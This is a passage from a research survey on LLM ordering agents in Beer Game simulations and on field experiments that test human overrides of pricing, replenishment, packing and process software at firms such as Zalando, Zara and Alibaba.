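| Budget cap | about 1,240 | 12% | about 1,570 |
| Reinforcement learning | 952 | 13% | 1,353 |

The cap reduced relative variation as much as the training did, and it can be used with models that a company cannot retrain. Training lowered the average cost much more than the cap did. Adding the cap to the trained model brought only a small extra gain.

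The training worked only when the four firms shared one model. When Long and colleagues trained a separate model for each firm on that firm's costs alone, the chain did worse than with the untrained model. They attribute this to the lack of system-wide cost information. However, their most successful training also scored each decision by the costs of the firm that made it, but it trained a single model on the experience of all four firms. Independent companies might find that hard to arrange, since each would have to contribute its order and cost records.

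The cap would also be harder to set in practice, because the researchers knew the total demand for all 25 weeks, while a company would have to forecast it. If demand then tripled, a cap of twice the forecast would stop the agents from buying beer that customers wanted.

### Biases like those of human planners

*AIM-Bench* looks for known human biases in the orders of language models. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *AIM-Bench*, tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and Qwen-2.5-72B on five inventory tasks, including the newsvendor problem and the Beer Game. In newsvendor experiments, people tend to order too close to average demand. Zhao and colleagues measure this with an anchoring factor α:

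q = μ + (1 − α)(q* − μ)

Here q is the order placed, μ is average demand and q* is the best order. An α of 0 means no bias, and an α of 1 means the model orders the average demand. The next table applies some of the measured factors to the carton example from earlier sections, with an average demand of 100 and a best order of 117.

| Model | α | Order in the carton example | Expected cost in euros |
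|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.405 | 110 | 33 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 100 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.375 | 94 | 48 |

The best order costs about 32 euros, so GPT-4.1's bias would be almost harmless here. DeepSeek-V3 ordered less than the average when it should have ordered more. Gemini showed no anchoring. A prompt that asked for slower, more reflective thinking reduced Qwen's factor from 0.7 to 0.255. The models were also less prone than people to chase the previous period's demand.

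Models that did well on one task did not necessarily do well on others. Gemini had the best newsvendor results but the strongest bullwhip effect in the Beer Game, where the standard deviation of orders grew by factors of 19 and 29 in the two reported measurements. GPT-4.1 had by far the lowest cost when a single firm ordered repeatedly with uncertain delivery times, but its costs in the Beer Game were higher than GPT-4o's. Giving the agents information about their partners reduced Qwen's two bullwhip ratios from 14 and 23 to 4 and 11. With the same information, GPT-4o began to copy its partners' orders and stopped responding to its own situation. Its ratio fell almost to zero as a result, so the low ratio is not evidence of stability.

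Giving a better model to only one firm may not help the supply chain as a whole. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran 20-week Beer Games with two weaker models, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, and two stronger ones, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, repeating each arrangement 32 times. All four models ordered as if they gave too little weight to goods in transit, as human players do. When the researchers gave a stronger model to the wholesaler, distributor or manufacturer alone, that firm's costs fell but the chain's total costs rose, so a firm that measured only its own costs would count the upgrade as a success. They explain that the stronger model still received only distorted orders and responded to them in ways that better served its own firm.

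Jiang and colleagues found that when all four firms had the stronger model, total costs fell by 35 per cent with the DeepSeek models and 12 per cent with the GPT models. Letting every agent see the stock and backlog of all firms reduced costs by a further 16 per cent with DeepSeek and 27 per cent with GPT. This conflicts with Long and colleagues' finding that stock data rarely helped. One possible reason is that Jiang and colleagues also told the agents with shared data to make "globally optimal decisions", so part of the gain may have come from that instruction.

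Jiang and colleagues also ran a simple rule that set a stock target from recent demand and subtracted goods already on the way. It showed no statistically significant bullwhip effect. They saw this as a drawback because they wanted agents that imitate people, but a company that wants steady orders has reason to try such a rule before an LLM agent.

### Newer models and missing parts of the business

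The models in these experiments are older or smaller than the strongest available in October 2026, and the large gains from one generation to the next suggest that newer ones could do better. Later results are mixed. In *EnterpriseBench*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) had a language model play only the retailer, while the other firms followed fixed rules. They compared nine ways of organising the model's work, such as asking it to criticise its own answer or having several copies discuss the order. Discussion between copies had the lowest cost of the nine methods with DeepSeek-V3, at about 19,400, but the highest with GPT-4.1, at about 54,700. Some of this difference may be chance, since identical runs varied so much in the experiments by Long and colleagues. Yang and colleagues also tested the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, and no method was consistently best across the four models.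 Their study does not replicate the work on agent bullwhip, because that would require agents in all four roles and many identical runs.

The Beer Game also leaves out much of what planners deal with. Its stock figures are always correct, whereas a real warehouse may have a damaged pallet that the system counts as saleable, or 20 cases that nobody has recorded. InventoryBench tested language models on one such problem, lost shipments, but most Beer Game agents never face any. The game also leaves out negotiation. If a real distributor's orders jumped from 4 cases to 36, the factory would probably call, and that conversation might prevent the overproduction that the game's ban on talking makes likely. Real suppliers also offer discounts, ration scarce goods and ask for more time.

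Producing 60 cases of beer too many in a simulation only loses points, but in a real supply chain someone has to pay for the excess, and the buyer, the supplier and the software vendor may disagree about who is liable. Even routine work involves more steps than choosing a quantity, so an agent could choose the right quantity and still fail to place the order. *SupChain-Bench* (Guan, Liu and Cao, 2026) tested whether models could carry out long supply-chain procedures with software tools and found substantial gaps in reliability.

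### What a supervisor could catch

A human supervisor of such agents would be looking for an error that is rare, differs from run to run and shows up in the stock figures only weeks later. Suppose the distributor's agent orders 40 cases in week 10 when 10 would have been enough. The beer arrives in week 13 at the earliest. A supervisor who watches only warehouse stock notices nothing for three weeks, while the agent places more orders and the factory reacts to them. If she instead watches stock plus goods on order minus backlog, she sees the excess in week 10 and can try to cancel the order before it reaches the factory in week 11.

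A supervisor could approve every order with four firms and one product. But an order for 40 cases can look reasonable after a shortage, and human players also tend to forget goods in transit, so a supervisor who sees only the proposed quantity and the empty shelf might well approve it. With thousands of products, she couldn't check each order. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual human role in automated replenishment as setting constraints and supervising execution. In the paper's Beer Game simulation, an agent's autonomy was only weakly linked to its firm's costs. More autonomy helped firms nearer the factory and hurt those nearer the customer, which suggests that a company should decide separately for each position in the chain how much to leave to the agent.

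Asking the model the same question several times could show the supervisor which orders to check, even though taking a vote among the answers doesn't make the orders stable. If ten answers range from 8 to 30 cases, the software could hold the order until she has checked the goods in transit. If all ten answers are 9, the order could go out. This idea is untested, and it would miss any error the model makes every time.

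A company could do much of the search for rare errors before the agents handle real orders. Thirty trial runs are too few. If one run in 100 ended in a disaster, 30 runs would have a 74 per cent chance of missing it, and the company would need about 300 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Simulation makes that many runs practical, but it reveals only the failures that the simulation can produce.

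The company could also keep the language model out of the weekly decision. *SabreAgent* (2026) uses a model to help design an ordering policy in advance, and the finished policy places the orders. If the policy has no random element, it gives the same order for the same data. A planner could run it on last year's demand, find a week in which it orders 40 cases instead of 10, and have someone correct the rule before any supplier receives an order.

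## Field experiments inside companies

A simulation includes only the demand and mishaps its designers put into it. A company can't learn from its own records how an override affects real sales, because those records don't contain what would have happened without the override.

Comparing the products a planner changed with the ones she left alone doesn't help much to judge her overrides, because she had a reason for choosing them. Suppose she overrides the software on 100 products out of 1,000, where she expects trouble. These 100 earn an average of 40 euros each and the other 900 earn 50, so her overrides seem to cost 10 euros apiece. But if the software's own orders would have earned only 30 euros each on those 100 products, she gained the company an average of 10 euros on each.

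Random assignment supplies the missing figure. The planner proposes her 100 overrides as usual, and a random draw lets 50 through and blocks the other 50. Since only chance separates the two groups, the value of an override is

effect = average profit where the override took effect − average profit where the company blocked it

which here is 40 − 30 = 10 euros. If profit varies between products with a standard deviation of 25 euros, this estimate has a standard error of 5 euros, so even an effect of that size would only just stand out from chance. Such trials therefore suit companies that make thousands of similar decisions.

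A company can also randomise who may override the software, or which version of it a worker uses. This shows whether one arrangement works better than another, but not whether any particular override was good.

### Car parts that buyers refused to drop

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, report a trial at a retailer of replacement car parts with stores across the United States. Its buyers choose what the stores stock. The retailer had introduced software that used local car registrations, the weather and each part's sales history to flag underperforming parts for removal. The buyers rejected more than half of these recommendations.

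According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*, the retailer followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in others chosen at random. The trial had to run for 12 months and cover more than 30,000 products because the industry turns over its stock only about once a year. A store that stocks one water pump for a particular model may or may not sell it in a given year, and neither result shows whether the buyer was right to stock it.

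Overall, the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent. They raised it for growth-stage parts, which were new to the market, by more than 23 per cent according to George Mason University, but lowered it for mature and declining parts, which made up the vast majority.

A new part has no sales history for the software to use. While a car is under warranty, its owner gets repairs from a dealer, who buys parts from the same manufacturers as the retailer. Buyers who talk to those manufacturers can find out which parts the dealers are ordering, and they told the researchers they had such conversations all the time. Once the retailer has sold a part for several years, this information adds little to the software's forecast, so s in the override condition is smaller, but b has not shrunk because the buyer's own errors remain.

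The interviews make this explanation plausible, but the trial randomised stores, not conversations with suppliers, so it did not test the explanation directly. A buyer without contacts might also have beaten the software on new parts, because the software forecast those parts badly. Either way, the retailer could let buyers override recommendations on new parts only. George Mason University suggests instead that buyers choose the products and the software allocates them among the stores.

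### Two reductions per vending machine

A company can limit how many products workers may override the software on and let them choose which ones. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, tested this with 553 workers at a Chinese retailer that runs more than 59,000 smart vending machines and sells 4,000 products. The researchers randomly assigned the workers to three groups. One group could not change the software's restocking quantities, one could change them freely, and one could only reduce them, for at most two products per machine.

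Unrestricted overrides cut stock by 1.95 per cent but also cut sales by 1.19 per cent. With the limit of two, stock fell by 1.28 per cent, about two-thirds as much, and sales did not fall.

The free overrides probably cost more than they saved. For example, a hypothetical machine might sell goods for 3,000 yuan a month at a margin of 40 per cent and hold 1,500 yuan of stock. Free overrides would cost it about 14 yuan of margin a month and release about 29 yuan of capital, which is worth 0.3 yuan a month at a monthly interest rate of 1 per cent. Only savings on goods that would otherwise have gone out of date could make up the difference.

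Zhao and colleagues attribute the better result under the limit to the workers' choice of products. To check this, they estimated local average treatment effects, which measure the effect on the products that workers actually changed:

effect per override = change in the average outcome ÷ change in the share of products overridden

For instance, if workers who could override freely had reduced one product in ten, a 1.19 per cent fall in average sales would mean that sales of those products fell by about 12 per cent. This assumes that the right to override affects sales only through the overrides themselves. The gains from the limit were largest for experienced workers, for products on which workers had strong incentives, and for products in the growth stage, as with the car parts.

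Workers may also have reasons of their own to change a prescription. Kawaguchi, in *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, ran an experiment at a Japanese drinks vending business, where software advised workers on which drinks to put in each machine. The workers earned more if they sold more, yet on average they were reluctant to follow the advice. According to HKUST (2022), they gave the extra work as the main reason. They became more willing once the algorithm included their own forecasts. The override condition does not account for a worker who skips a change of assortment to avoid extra work, because that choice reflects neither private information nor a forecasting error.

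### Packing boxes for people who won't use them

Effort also matters in Alibaba's Chinese warehouses, where software specifies which items packers should put in each box, and in what order, to minimise empty space. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, found that packers departed from the instructions for 5.8 per cent of packages, typically by using a larger box, which takes extra packing time and cardboard.

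They distinguish two causes of deviation. In an information deviation, the packer has information that the software lacks and finds a better solution. She may see, for example, that a padded jacket will squash flat. In a complexity deviation, she can't or won't carry out the instruction exactly. Seven items may fit into the prescribed box only if she stacks them one way, and after two attempts she uses a bigger box.

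The researchers built an algorithm that expects this. A machine-learning model first estimates how likely the packer is to switch to a larger box. Where the chance is high, the software changes its instruction before the package reaches her. An invented package shows when this pays. Suppose the small box takes 60 seconds if the items go in as planned, and 100 seconds if the packer tries, gives up and fetches a larger one. Starting with the larger box takes 65 seconds. If p is the chance that she switches, the small box takes an average of

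60 + 40p seconds

and the larger box is quicker whenever p exceeds 12.5 per cent. The cost of cardboard raises that threshold somewhat.

In the field experiment, the researchers randomly assigned orders to the new algorithm or to Alibaba's original one. Among the packages the model targeted, the share that packers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5 to 23.8 per cent, and average packing time fell by 4.5 per cent. Packers deviated from the algorithm's prescription on few packages overall, so the model was evidently good at finding the awkward ones. Miller (2020), in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, puts the potential saving for Alibaba at more than 2.6 million dollars a year.

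In Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's model, partial adherence changes the best advice only when one decision affects the next. In the warehouse, each package is a separate decision, but adherence depends on how difficult the instruction is, and a failed attempt takes time. So it makes sense for the software to account for how the packer is likely to respond, even for a single box. The experiment doesn't show what would have happened if Alibaba had forbidden packers to switch boxes. Some would presumably have spent longer trying to close the small box.

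Packers who use a different box from the one an algorithm recommends do not necessarily dislike algorithms. In a 2019 experiment at an Alibaba warehouse, researchers led some of the workers who collect goods to believe that an algorithm set their workload, and others to believe that a manager did. UCLA Anderson Review reports that the workers who believed an algorithm was responsible thought the process fairer and were 15.6 per cent more productive, after adjustment for workload and other differences. The estimate is rough because the experiment included only 50 workers.

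### Ordering in convenience stores

A chain of convenience stores in mainland China tried a much simpler system, introducing it in some stores and leaving others unchanged (Li, Wang and Xu, 2025, *Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores*). The software forecast demand with a moving average of past sales and recommended when to order and how much, and the store managers decided. According to Chong's *Digitally-assisted empowerment*, the trial covered about 20 stores, each with some 1,000 items, and ran for more than six months in 2019.

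The service level, a measure of how reliably a store can meet demand from stock, improved by 2.9 per cent, with no extra stock and no loss of sales. The stores achieved this by ordering earlier and in smaller quantities. Suppose a shop sells 10 bottles of a drink a day and deliveries take two days. If the manager orders 40 bottles whenever stock falls to 20, the last bottle sells just as the delivery arrives, and any busy day empties the shelf. If she orders 20 bottles whenever stock falls to 30, she has 10 bottles to spare. Average stock is 20 bottles in both cases:

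average stock = spare stock at delivery + half the order = 0 + 20 = 10 + 10

The second policy requires an order every two days instead of every four, which is inconvenient for anyone who has to count bottles before each order. With the software, managers' daily ordering time still fell by 36.5 per cent, from 72 to about 45 minutes.

Managers often ordered popular items earlier or in larger quantities than the software recommended. They told the researchers that they expected increases in demand that the software had not yet detected. For example, a heatwave would increase drink sales, and offices near stores in business districts made large purchases for corporate events. Managers tended to postpone orders for slow-moving items because they feared being left with unsold stock.

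Li and colleagues conclude that the managers' discretion complements a basic algorithm. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, the abstract of a talk that may concern the same trial, is more critical of store managers. It reports that they constantly postponed recommended orders, rushed to place others and inflated quantities. They complied least when the algorithm was most precise, and most when it was least precise and their own judgement would have been most valuable. The abstract calls this pattern a "compliance trap". A manager may, for example, trust her own judgement on bottled water, whose steady sales the software forecasts well, but rely on the software for ice cream in changeable weather, when its forecasts are no better than hers.

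The trial can't show which account is right, because managers could override the software in every store that had it. The 2.9 per cent therefore measures the combined effect of the software and the overrides, compared with managers working alone. A third group of stores that placed the recommended orders automatically would have shown what the overrides contributed. If the chain chose which stores received the system, those stores may also have differed from the others from the start.

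The software also led most managers to order from home or while commuting instead of in the store. They found this more convenient, but they could no longer check the shelves as they ordered, for example to see how many rice balls were about to expire. This could make their overrides less valuable over time.

### Category managers at Zalando

The store managers were in the loop, since no order went out without them. At the online fashion retailer Zalando, software sets discounts by itself while people monitor it. Companies have good reason to monitor such software. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca recall in *Believing in Analytics*, their paper on the markdown system at the fashion chain Zara, that unsupervised pricing programs once priced a textbook at 23 million dollars.

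Each week, Zalando's software chooses a discount between 0 and 70 per cent for every product in every country. Category managers can override it, but only to lower the price, and they must apply the same discount in every country. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, tested these overrides in two experiments by randomly blocking some of them without telling the managers. The researchers put similar products in the same experimental group, because a customer who finds one pair of black boots too expensive may buy another, which would distort a comparison between the two.

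Managers' overrides of the software's prices were ranked beforehand by the difference in profit margin between the two prices, as predicted by the company's own forecast. The first experiment, with about 33,000 products in 12 countries, covered only the worse half of the overrides. The second, with about 650,000 products in eight countries, blocked all overrides in the treatment group.

| Overrides blocked | Revenue | Profit |
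|---|---|---|
| First experiment, worse half (15 days) | −60% | +237% |
| Second experiment, worse half (13 days) | −21% | +10.5%, within the margin of error |
| Second experiment, better half (13 days) | −51% | −32% |
| Second experiment, all overrides | −38% | −13%, within the margin of error |

The 237 per cent looks so large mainly because profit at the managers' prices was small. At those prices, one half of the products in that experiment lost money on average. The second experiment is more useful for policy. Blocking every override brought no gain in profit, and blocking the better half did clear harm. Both experiments were short, however. Blocking the discounts left many clothes unsold, and two weeks was not long enough to show what Zalando later had to do to get rid of them.

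Huelden and colleagues believe that guardrails explain the good overrides. Zalando limits how far the software may change a price from one week to the next, to prevent costly mistakes when forecasts are uncertain, but managers can go beyond that limit. If the forecast also supports a deeper discount, only the guardrail kept the software from setting it. The managers' knowledge of fashion is probably not the explanation, because the ranking came from the company's own forecast, so the software could already predict which overrides would do well. The bad overrides came partly from the uniform discount, which might clear a slow-selling coat in Spain while giving away margin in Sweden, where it was selling well.

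### Choosing machines in a chip factory

Manufacturers often use software to decide what to change about a process, and the change then stays in place for months. *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality* (Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel, 2022) studies such a case at a Hitachi ABB semiconductor plant in Lenzburg, Switzerland. Each silicon wafer goes through 200 processes before the plant cuts it into 62 transistor chips and tests them. The yield is the share of chips that pass.

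The researchers trained a model to predict yield from 3,614 measurements on each of 1,197 past batches. Such a model is too complicated to read directly, so they used SHAP values, which split each prediction into contributions from the individual measurements:

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

Here φ₀ is the average prediction and each φⱼ is the amount that measurement j adds or subtracts. If the average is 82 and the model predicts 70 for one batch, the contributions might be −9 from a pressure reading, −4 from a layer's thickness and +1 from everything else. To find out which of the 200 processes mattered most, the researchers added up the average size of the contributions from each process's measurements, ignoring plus and minus signs:

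Θₖ = sum over the measurements j in process k of the average of |φⱼ| across all batches

An implantation process, which adds impurities to the silicon, had the highest figure at 4.18, followed by an etching process at 2.30. The figure was below 0.1 for 159 of the 200 processes.

The explanation directed the engineers to measured values that they couldn't set directly, but they suggested that these might depend on which machine had handled the wafers. The plant had three machines for implantation and four for etching. When the model's contributions were averaged for each machine, one implantation machine and one etching machine appeared best. The engineers confirmed that the plant could send all the wafers through those two without creating a bottleneck.

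Hitachi ABB then tested the choice on a new batch of 24 wafers, six for each combination of the machines that the model rated worst and best. Everything else about their production was the same. The company disguised its true yields by converting them to a scale from 0 to 100.

| Yield on the company's scale | Worst etching machine | Best etching machine |
|---|---|---|
| Worst implantation machine | 38.2 | 85.7 |
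| Best implantation machine | 50.6 | 86.0 |

The choice of etching machine made a very large difference. With the best etching machine, using the better implantation machine added almost nothing. Experts at the plant then concluded that the likely causes were particles shed by the poor implantation machines and scratches made by one type of etching machine as it loaded the wafers.

The main published result is a 21.7 per cent reduction in yield loss, the share of chips that the plant has to scrap. A plant that scrapped 10 per cent of its chips would then scrap 7.8 per cent. The figure compares the six wafers that went through both good machines, which scored 86.0, with the average of past batches, which was 82.1. It is much less certain than the comparison within the batch. Past batches had a standard deviation of 12.3, and about half scored above 85.5, so one ordinary batch could have produced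 the same improvement by luck. The model did predict a gain of about 4 points from the two changes, close to the actual 3.9.

The company then applied the method to a different chip, and yield loss was 51.3 per cent lower in July and August 2020 than in February to June. There was no control group, so anything else that changed that summer could have contributed. The company's usual methods, correlation analysis and expert knowledge, had not identified the two processes responsible, which is the best evidence in the study that the engineers would not have found the improvements without the model.

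### Why production has fewer decisions to randomise

Other reports from production describe similar uses of explanations, but with weaker comparisons. *AI Explainability 360* (2021), a paper on a set of software tools, includes one from another chip manufacturer, where engineers asked for a small decision tree because they were comfortable reading one. The tree singled out certain pressures, acid concentrations and the time since the last cleaning. An engineer tightened control of some of these, and the number of wafers within specification rose by 1.3 per cent, though the rise may have had other causes. *Enhancing the Product Quality of the Injection Process Using eXplainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes giving injection-moulding experts a recommended range for each important setting. A plant could test such advice by randomly choosing the shifts on which operators receive it.

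Maintenance is harder to test because breakdowns are rare. Suppose 10 per cent of a company's pumps break down each year, and software that schedules their maintenance would halve that. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement within a year, the company would need about 435 pumps maintained on the software's schedule and another 435 maintained without it. While a retailer with 30,000 products can easily find enough cases, a plant with 60 pumps would have to wait many years or join with other plants. The plant could instead measure earlier signs of trouble, such as vibration, but it would have to assume that less vibration means fewer breakdowns.

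### Does private information decide the result?

The car-parts trial most clearly supports the idea that overrides help when people know something the software doesn't. The vending trial also supports it, since experienced workers and newer products gained most from the limit on overrides. But differences in knowledge don't explain why workers who could override freely did worse than those with a limit. The researchers had assigned the rules at random, so both groups should have known about the same amount. Without a limit, workers probably also made changes for which they had little reason, and these outweighed the good ones.

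Zalando's results fit the idea less well. The company could have used the software's forecast to identify the better overrides in advance, so part of their value came from relaxing a guardrail rather than from anything only the managers knew. Zalando might therefore do as well by loosening the guardrail whenever the forecast was reliable enough. In the Alibaba warehouse, whether packers followed the software depended partly on how much trouble its instructions caused them, and changing the instructions helped even though the packers' knowledge stayed the same.

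A company could test the role of private information directly by asking planners to explain each override before it blocks some at random. Suppose planners propose 400 overrides, of which 200 rest on a specific fact that the software lacks, such as a call from a supplier, and 200 rest on a general feeling that the order looks wrong. The company then blocks half of each group at random. If only the overrides based on a specific fact raise profit, the company can require such a fact for future overrides. If both kinds raise profit, the planners know more than they can put into words, and that requirement would waste some of their knowledge. The test would cost the company the profit it would have earned from the good overrides among the 200 it blocked.

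## Operating records of how people follow and change prescriptions

Many companies already store what their software recommended, what the planner did and what happened next. An analyst can compare these three over thousands of decisions without blocking anyone's overrides. The records often cover years, and they show people doing their ordinary jobs. Most of the studies in this section come from retail, but one includes three manufacturers.

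### Why overridden and accepted decisions differ

Planners choose which recommendations to override, so comparing overridden with accepted decisions mixes the effect of the override with the difficulty of the case. Demand forecasts from three manufacturers and a retailer, reported in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), show how misleading such a comparison can be. The error is the gap between forecast and actual sales as a percentage of actual sales, and the mean errors leave out the most extreme cases.

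| Forecasts | Mean error, software | Mean error, final | Median error, software | Median error, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, unchanged | 60.5% | 60.5% | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| Manufacturers, raised | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, unchanged | 19.3% | 19.3% | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| Retailer, raised | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
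| Retailer, lowered | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

When the manufacturers' planners raised forecasts, they increased the mean error from 29.1 to 39.6 per cent. The forecasts they left alone had a mean error of 60.5 per cent, so comparing the raised forecasts with the unchanged ones would wrongly suggest that raising them had helped. At the retailer, planners who lowered forecasts reduced the error from 40.9 to 28.5 per cent. That was still higher than the error of the unchanged forecasts, so the same comparison would wrongly suggest that lowering them had done harm.

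Fildes and colleagues could make the fairer comparison because they could check both forecasts against actual sales. If the software forecasts 100 cartons, the planner changes this to 130 and customers buy 110, the software's error is 10 cartons and the planner's is 20.

Records of prices and stocking decisions show only what happened under the decision the manager made. When a manager sells a coat for 40 euros instead of the recommended 60, nobody learns how many would have sold at 60. The analyst has to look for similar coats that stayed at 60, and can match them by age, stock and past sales, but not by what only the manager knew. Suppose two stores have identical sales histories, and one manager cuts her order because she knows that the road outside her store is about to close. Her sales then fall while the other store's don't, and her override looks harmful in the records. Matching is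 therefore least reliable when managers act on important private information, unless someone wrote that information down at the time.

### Raised and lowered forecasts at four companies

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), the published version of the study, covers more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes. It finds that planners' adjustments improved average accuracy in three of the four companies. Larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy more, while smaller ones often reduced it. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones.

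The 2006 version describes three manufacturers and a retailer. One manufacturer made pharmaceuticals, one food and one household products, and their planners adjusted between 61 and 92 per cent of the monthly forecasts. The retailer forecast weekly and adjusted 8 per cent of forecasts in one product group and 14 per cent in another. Staff from forecasting, marketing, production and sales usually agreed the changes in a meeting.

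Fildes and colleagues argue that size matters because it reflects the quality of the planners' information. Planners hedge with a small change when they have heard only a vague rumour, and make a large one when they are sure. The records fit this explanation. At the manufacturers, 55 per cent of small upward changes (those below the median size) went in the right direction, compared with 74 per cent of large ones. At the retailer, the figures were 36 and 61 per cent. However, the study used the size of a change to measure how reliable the information was, so it did not test the explanation independently.

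The researchers suggest that the direction of a change mattered because planners were optimistic and expected too much from good news, such as a promotion. Half of the retailer's upward changes went in the wrong direction. Bad timing doesn't explain these errors. If a promotion had merely started late, raising the next forecast should have been right. But when the manufacturers' planners changed a forecast in the wrong direction and then raised the next one, 43 per cent of those increases were also wrong.

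The upward changes may also look worse than they were for two other reasons. First, if actual sales are 100, a forecast that is too low can't be wrong by more than 100 per cent, but a forecast of 400 is wrong by 300 per cent. A few huge overestimates can therefore dominate the mean, and at the manufacturers the median error of the raised forecasts fell. Second, the retailer's planners often entered the amount they wanted to stock instead of the demand they expected. In the carton example, 117 is the best order, but a planner who changes a forecast of 100 to 117 makes a forecasting error of 17 if 100 customers come.

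The results also depend on how good the software was. All four companies used simple methods that nobody had tuned to their data, and at the retailer, using the previous week's sales as the forecast was more accurate than the software. Planners had many errors to correct in 2003 to 2005, and today's planners may have fewer.

### Which changes to let through

A company that reads that small adjustments often do harm might decide to forbid them. Fildes and colleagues tested this on later data from the same companies, by removing the smaller half of the changes. They also tested a formula that gives the software's forecast and the planner's change separate weights:

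new forecast = a · software's forecast + b · planner's change

They estimated a and b from about 80 per cent of each company's data, separately for increases and reductions. If a is 1 and b is 0.3, for instance, an increase from 100 to 140 becomes one to 112. The table shows mean errors on the remaining data.

| Forecasts | Software | Planners | Small changes removed | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
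| Manufacturers, raised | 32.3% | 42.5% | 45.1% | 32.9% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 52.6% | 29.8% | 36.0% | 28.6% |
| Retailer, raised | 30.3% | 47.7% | 47.3% | 27.4% |
| Retailer, lowered | 35.2% | 23.6% | 27.0% | 18.9% |

Removing the small changes made the lowered forecasts less accurate and did little or nothing for the raised ones. Many small reductions were cautious but in the right direction, so forbidding them gives up a modest gain each time. The most damaging mistakes were large increases, which a minimum-size rule would have allowed. Accepting reductions and questioning large increases fits these records better than such a rule.

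Reweighting did best overall, but planners may put less effort into changes that a formula will shrink, or exaggerate them to compensate. A planner who wants an increase of 40 and knows that b is 0.3 can enter 133. The company would then have to estimate b again.

### Orders moved to quiet days

In a forecasting study, the planner and the software predict the same quantity, whereas store managers may have costs that the ordering software omits. Van Donselaar and colleagues (2010), in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, studied orders, deliveries and till records for 19,417 combinations of item and store in five supermarkets of one chain. When the software recommended orders for busy days, the managers consistently moved them to earlier, quieter days.

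A hypothetical example shows why this can be sensible. A store's regular staff can unpack 400 cartons a day, and each carton above that costs 0.50 euros in overtime. Storing a carton costs 0.03 euros a day. The software orders 200 cartons for Wednesday and 600 for Friday.

| | Wednesday | Friday | Overtime | Extra storage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software's plan | 200 | 600 | €100 | €0 | €100 |
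| Manager's plan | 400 | 400 | €0 | €12 | €12 |

The software's objective includes only storage costs, so by that measure the manager wasted 12 euros, although she saved the store 88 euros. The same move would be a mistake for bread, which would be stale by Friday, or for goods that don't fit on the shelf, which staff would have to handle twice.

Van Donselaar and colleagues found that product characteristics explained much of the managers' behaviour, including shelf space, demand uncertainty and case size relative to average sales. They conclude that managers improved on the software by taking account of handling work and of the sales they could gain from fuller shelves. A regression can't prove the managers' motives, and some may have only wanted a lighter workload on Friday, which would have led to the same orders.

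The researchers then built a method that learned from the managers' changes and applied them to the software's orders. It spread the handling work more evenly than the managers had, with a similar amount of stock. Once a company knows why people keep making the same change, it can have the software make that change.

The same idea may work one step further up the supply chain. In the master's thesis *Order Advancement in a Multi-Item Two-Echelon System*, Ten Hagen calculated what would happen if a retail chain brought forward some store orders to even out the work in its distribution centre. In the chain's past data, this halved the shortage of picking capacity without major problems in the stores. The calculation doesn't show how store managers would have reacted to unexpected deliveries.

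### Clearance prices at Zara

At Zara, managers set clearance prices with a different goal from that of the pricing software, which was designed to maximise revenue. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca examined 374,366 price observations for women's clothing from seven clearance sales between winter 2010 and winter 2013. Each week, one manager per country set the prices with a recommendation from the software. A 2008 pilot of the software in two countries had raised clearance revenue by 5.8 per cent.

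Before the software arrived, managers had worked with a simple measure of when the stock would run out:

run-out week = current week + stock left / last week's sales

If 300 jumpers remain in week 4 and 30 sold last week, the stock will last until week 14 at that rate. A sale usually ends after 10 to 12 weeks, so the manager would cut the price. Suppose 240 jumpers would sell before the sale ends at the current price of 20 euros, and all 300 would sell at 15 euros. The price cut would sell all the stock but reduce revenue from 4,800 euros to 4,500.

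In winter 2010, managers of countries where Zara owned the stores followed 61.0 per cent of the price recommendations, and managers of franchise countries followed 46.4 per cent. When they deviated, they mostly chose a lower price. The probability of a deviation rose by about 0.9 percentage points in both groups for each additional week that the stock would last. Managers' bonuses depended on revenue, so their pay gave them no reason to put clearing the stock first. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca believe managers kept to their old rule because the screen still displayed stock and speed of sales prominently.

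Workload had opposite effects in the two groups. With each additional price to set within a product group, managers of Zara's own stores became 2.6 percentage points more likely to deviate from the software's recommendations, often by merging prices so that they had fewer to manage. Franchise managers became 1.5 points less likely to deviate, perhaps because they left the harder problems to the software. A company therefore can't predict from workload alone whether busy people will follow its software's recommendations.

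Zara changed the screen twice. In summer 2011 it added the revenue measure the software was maximising, which is clearance revenue divided by the value of the initial stock at regular prices, but this had no significant effect. In summer 2012 it added the manager's own figure for the same week of the previous year, so a manager who saw 43 could also see that last year's figure had been 40.

The researchers estimated the effect by comparing changes in the two groups:

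effect = change in franchise adherence − change in own-store adherence

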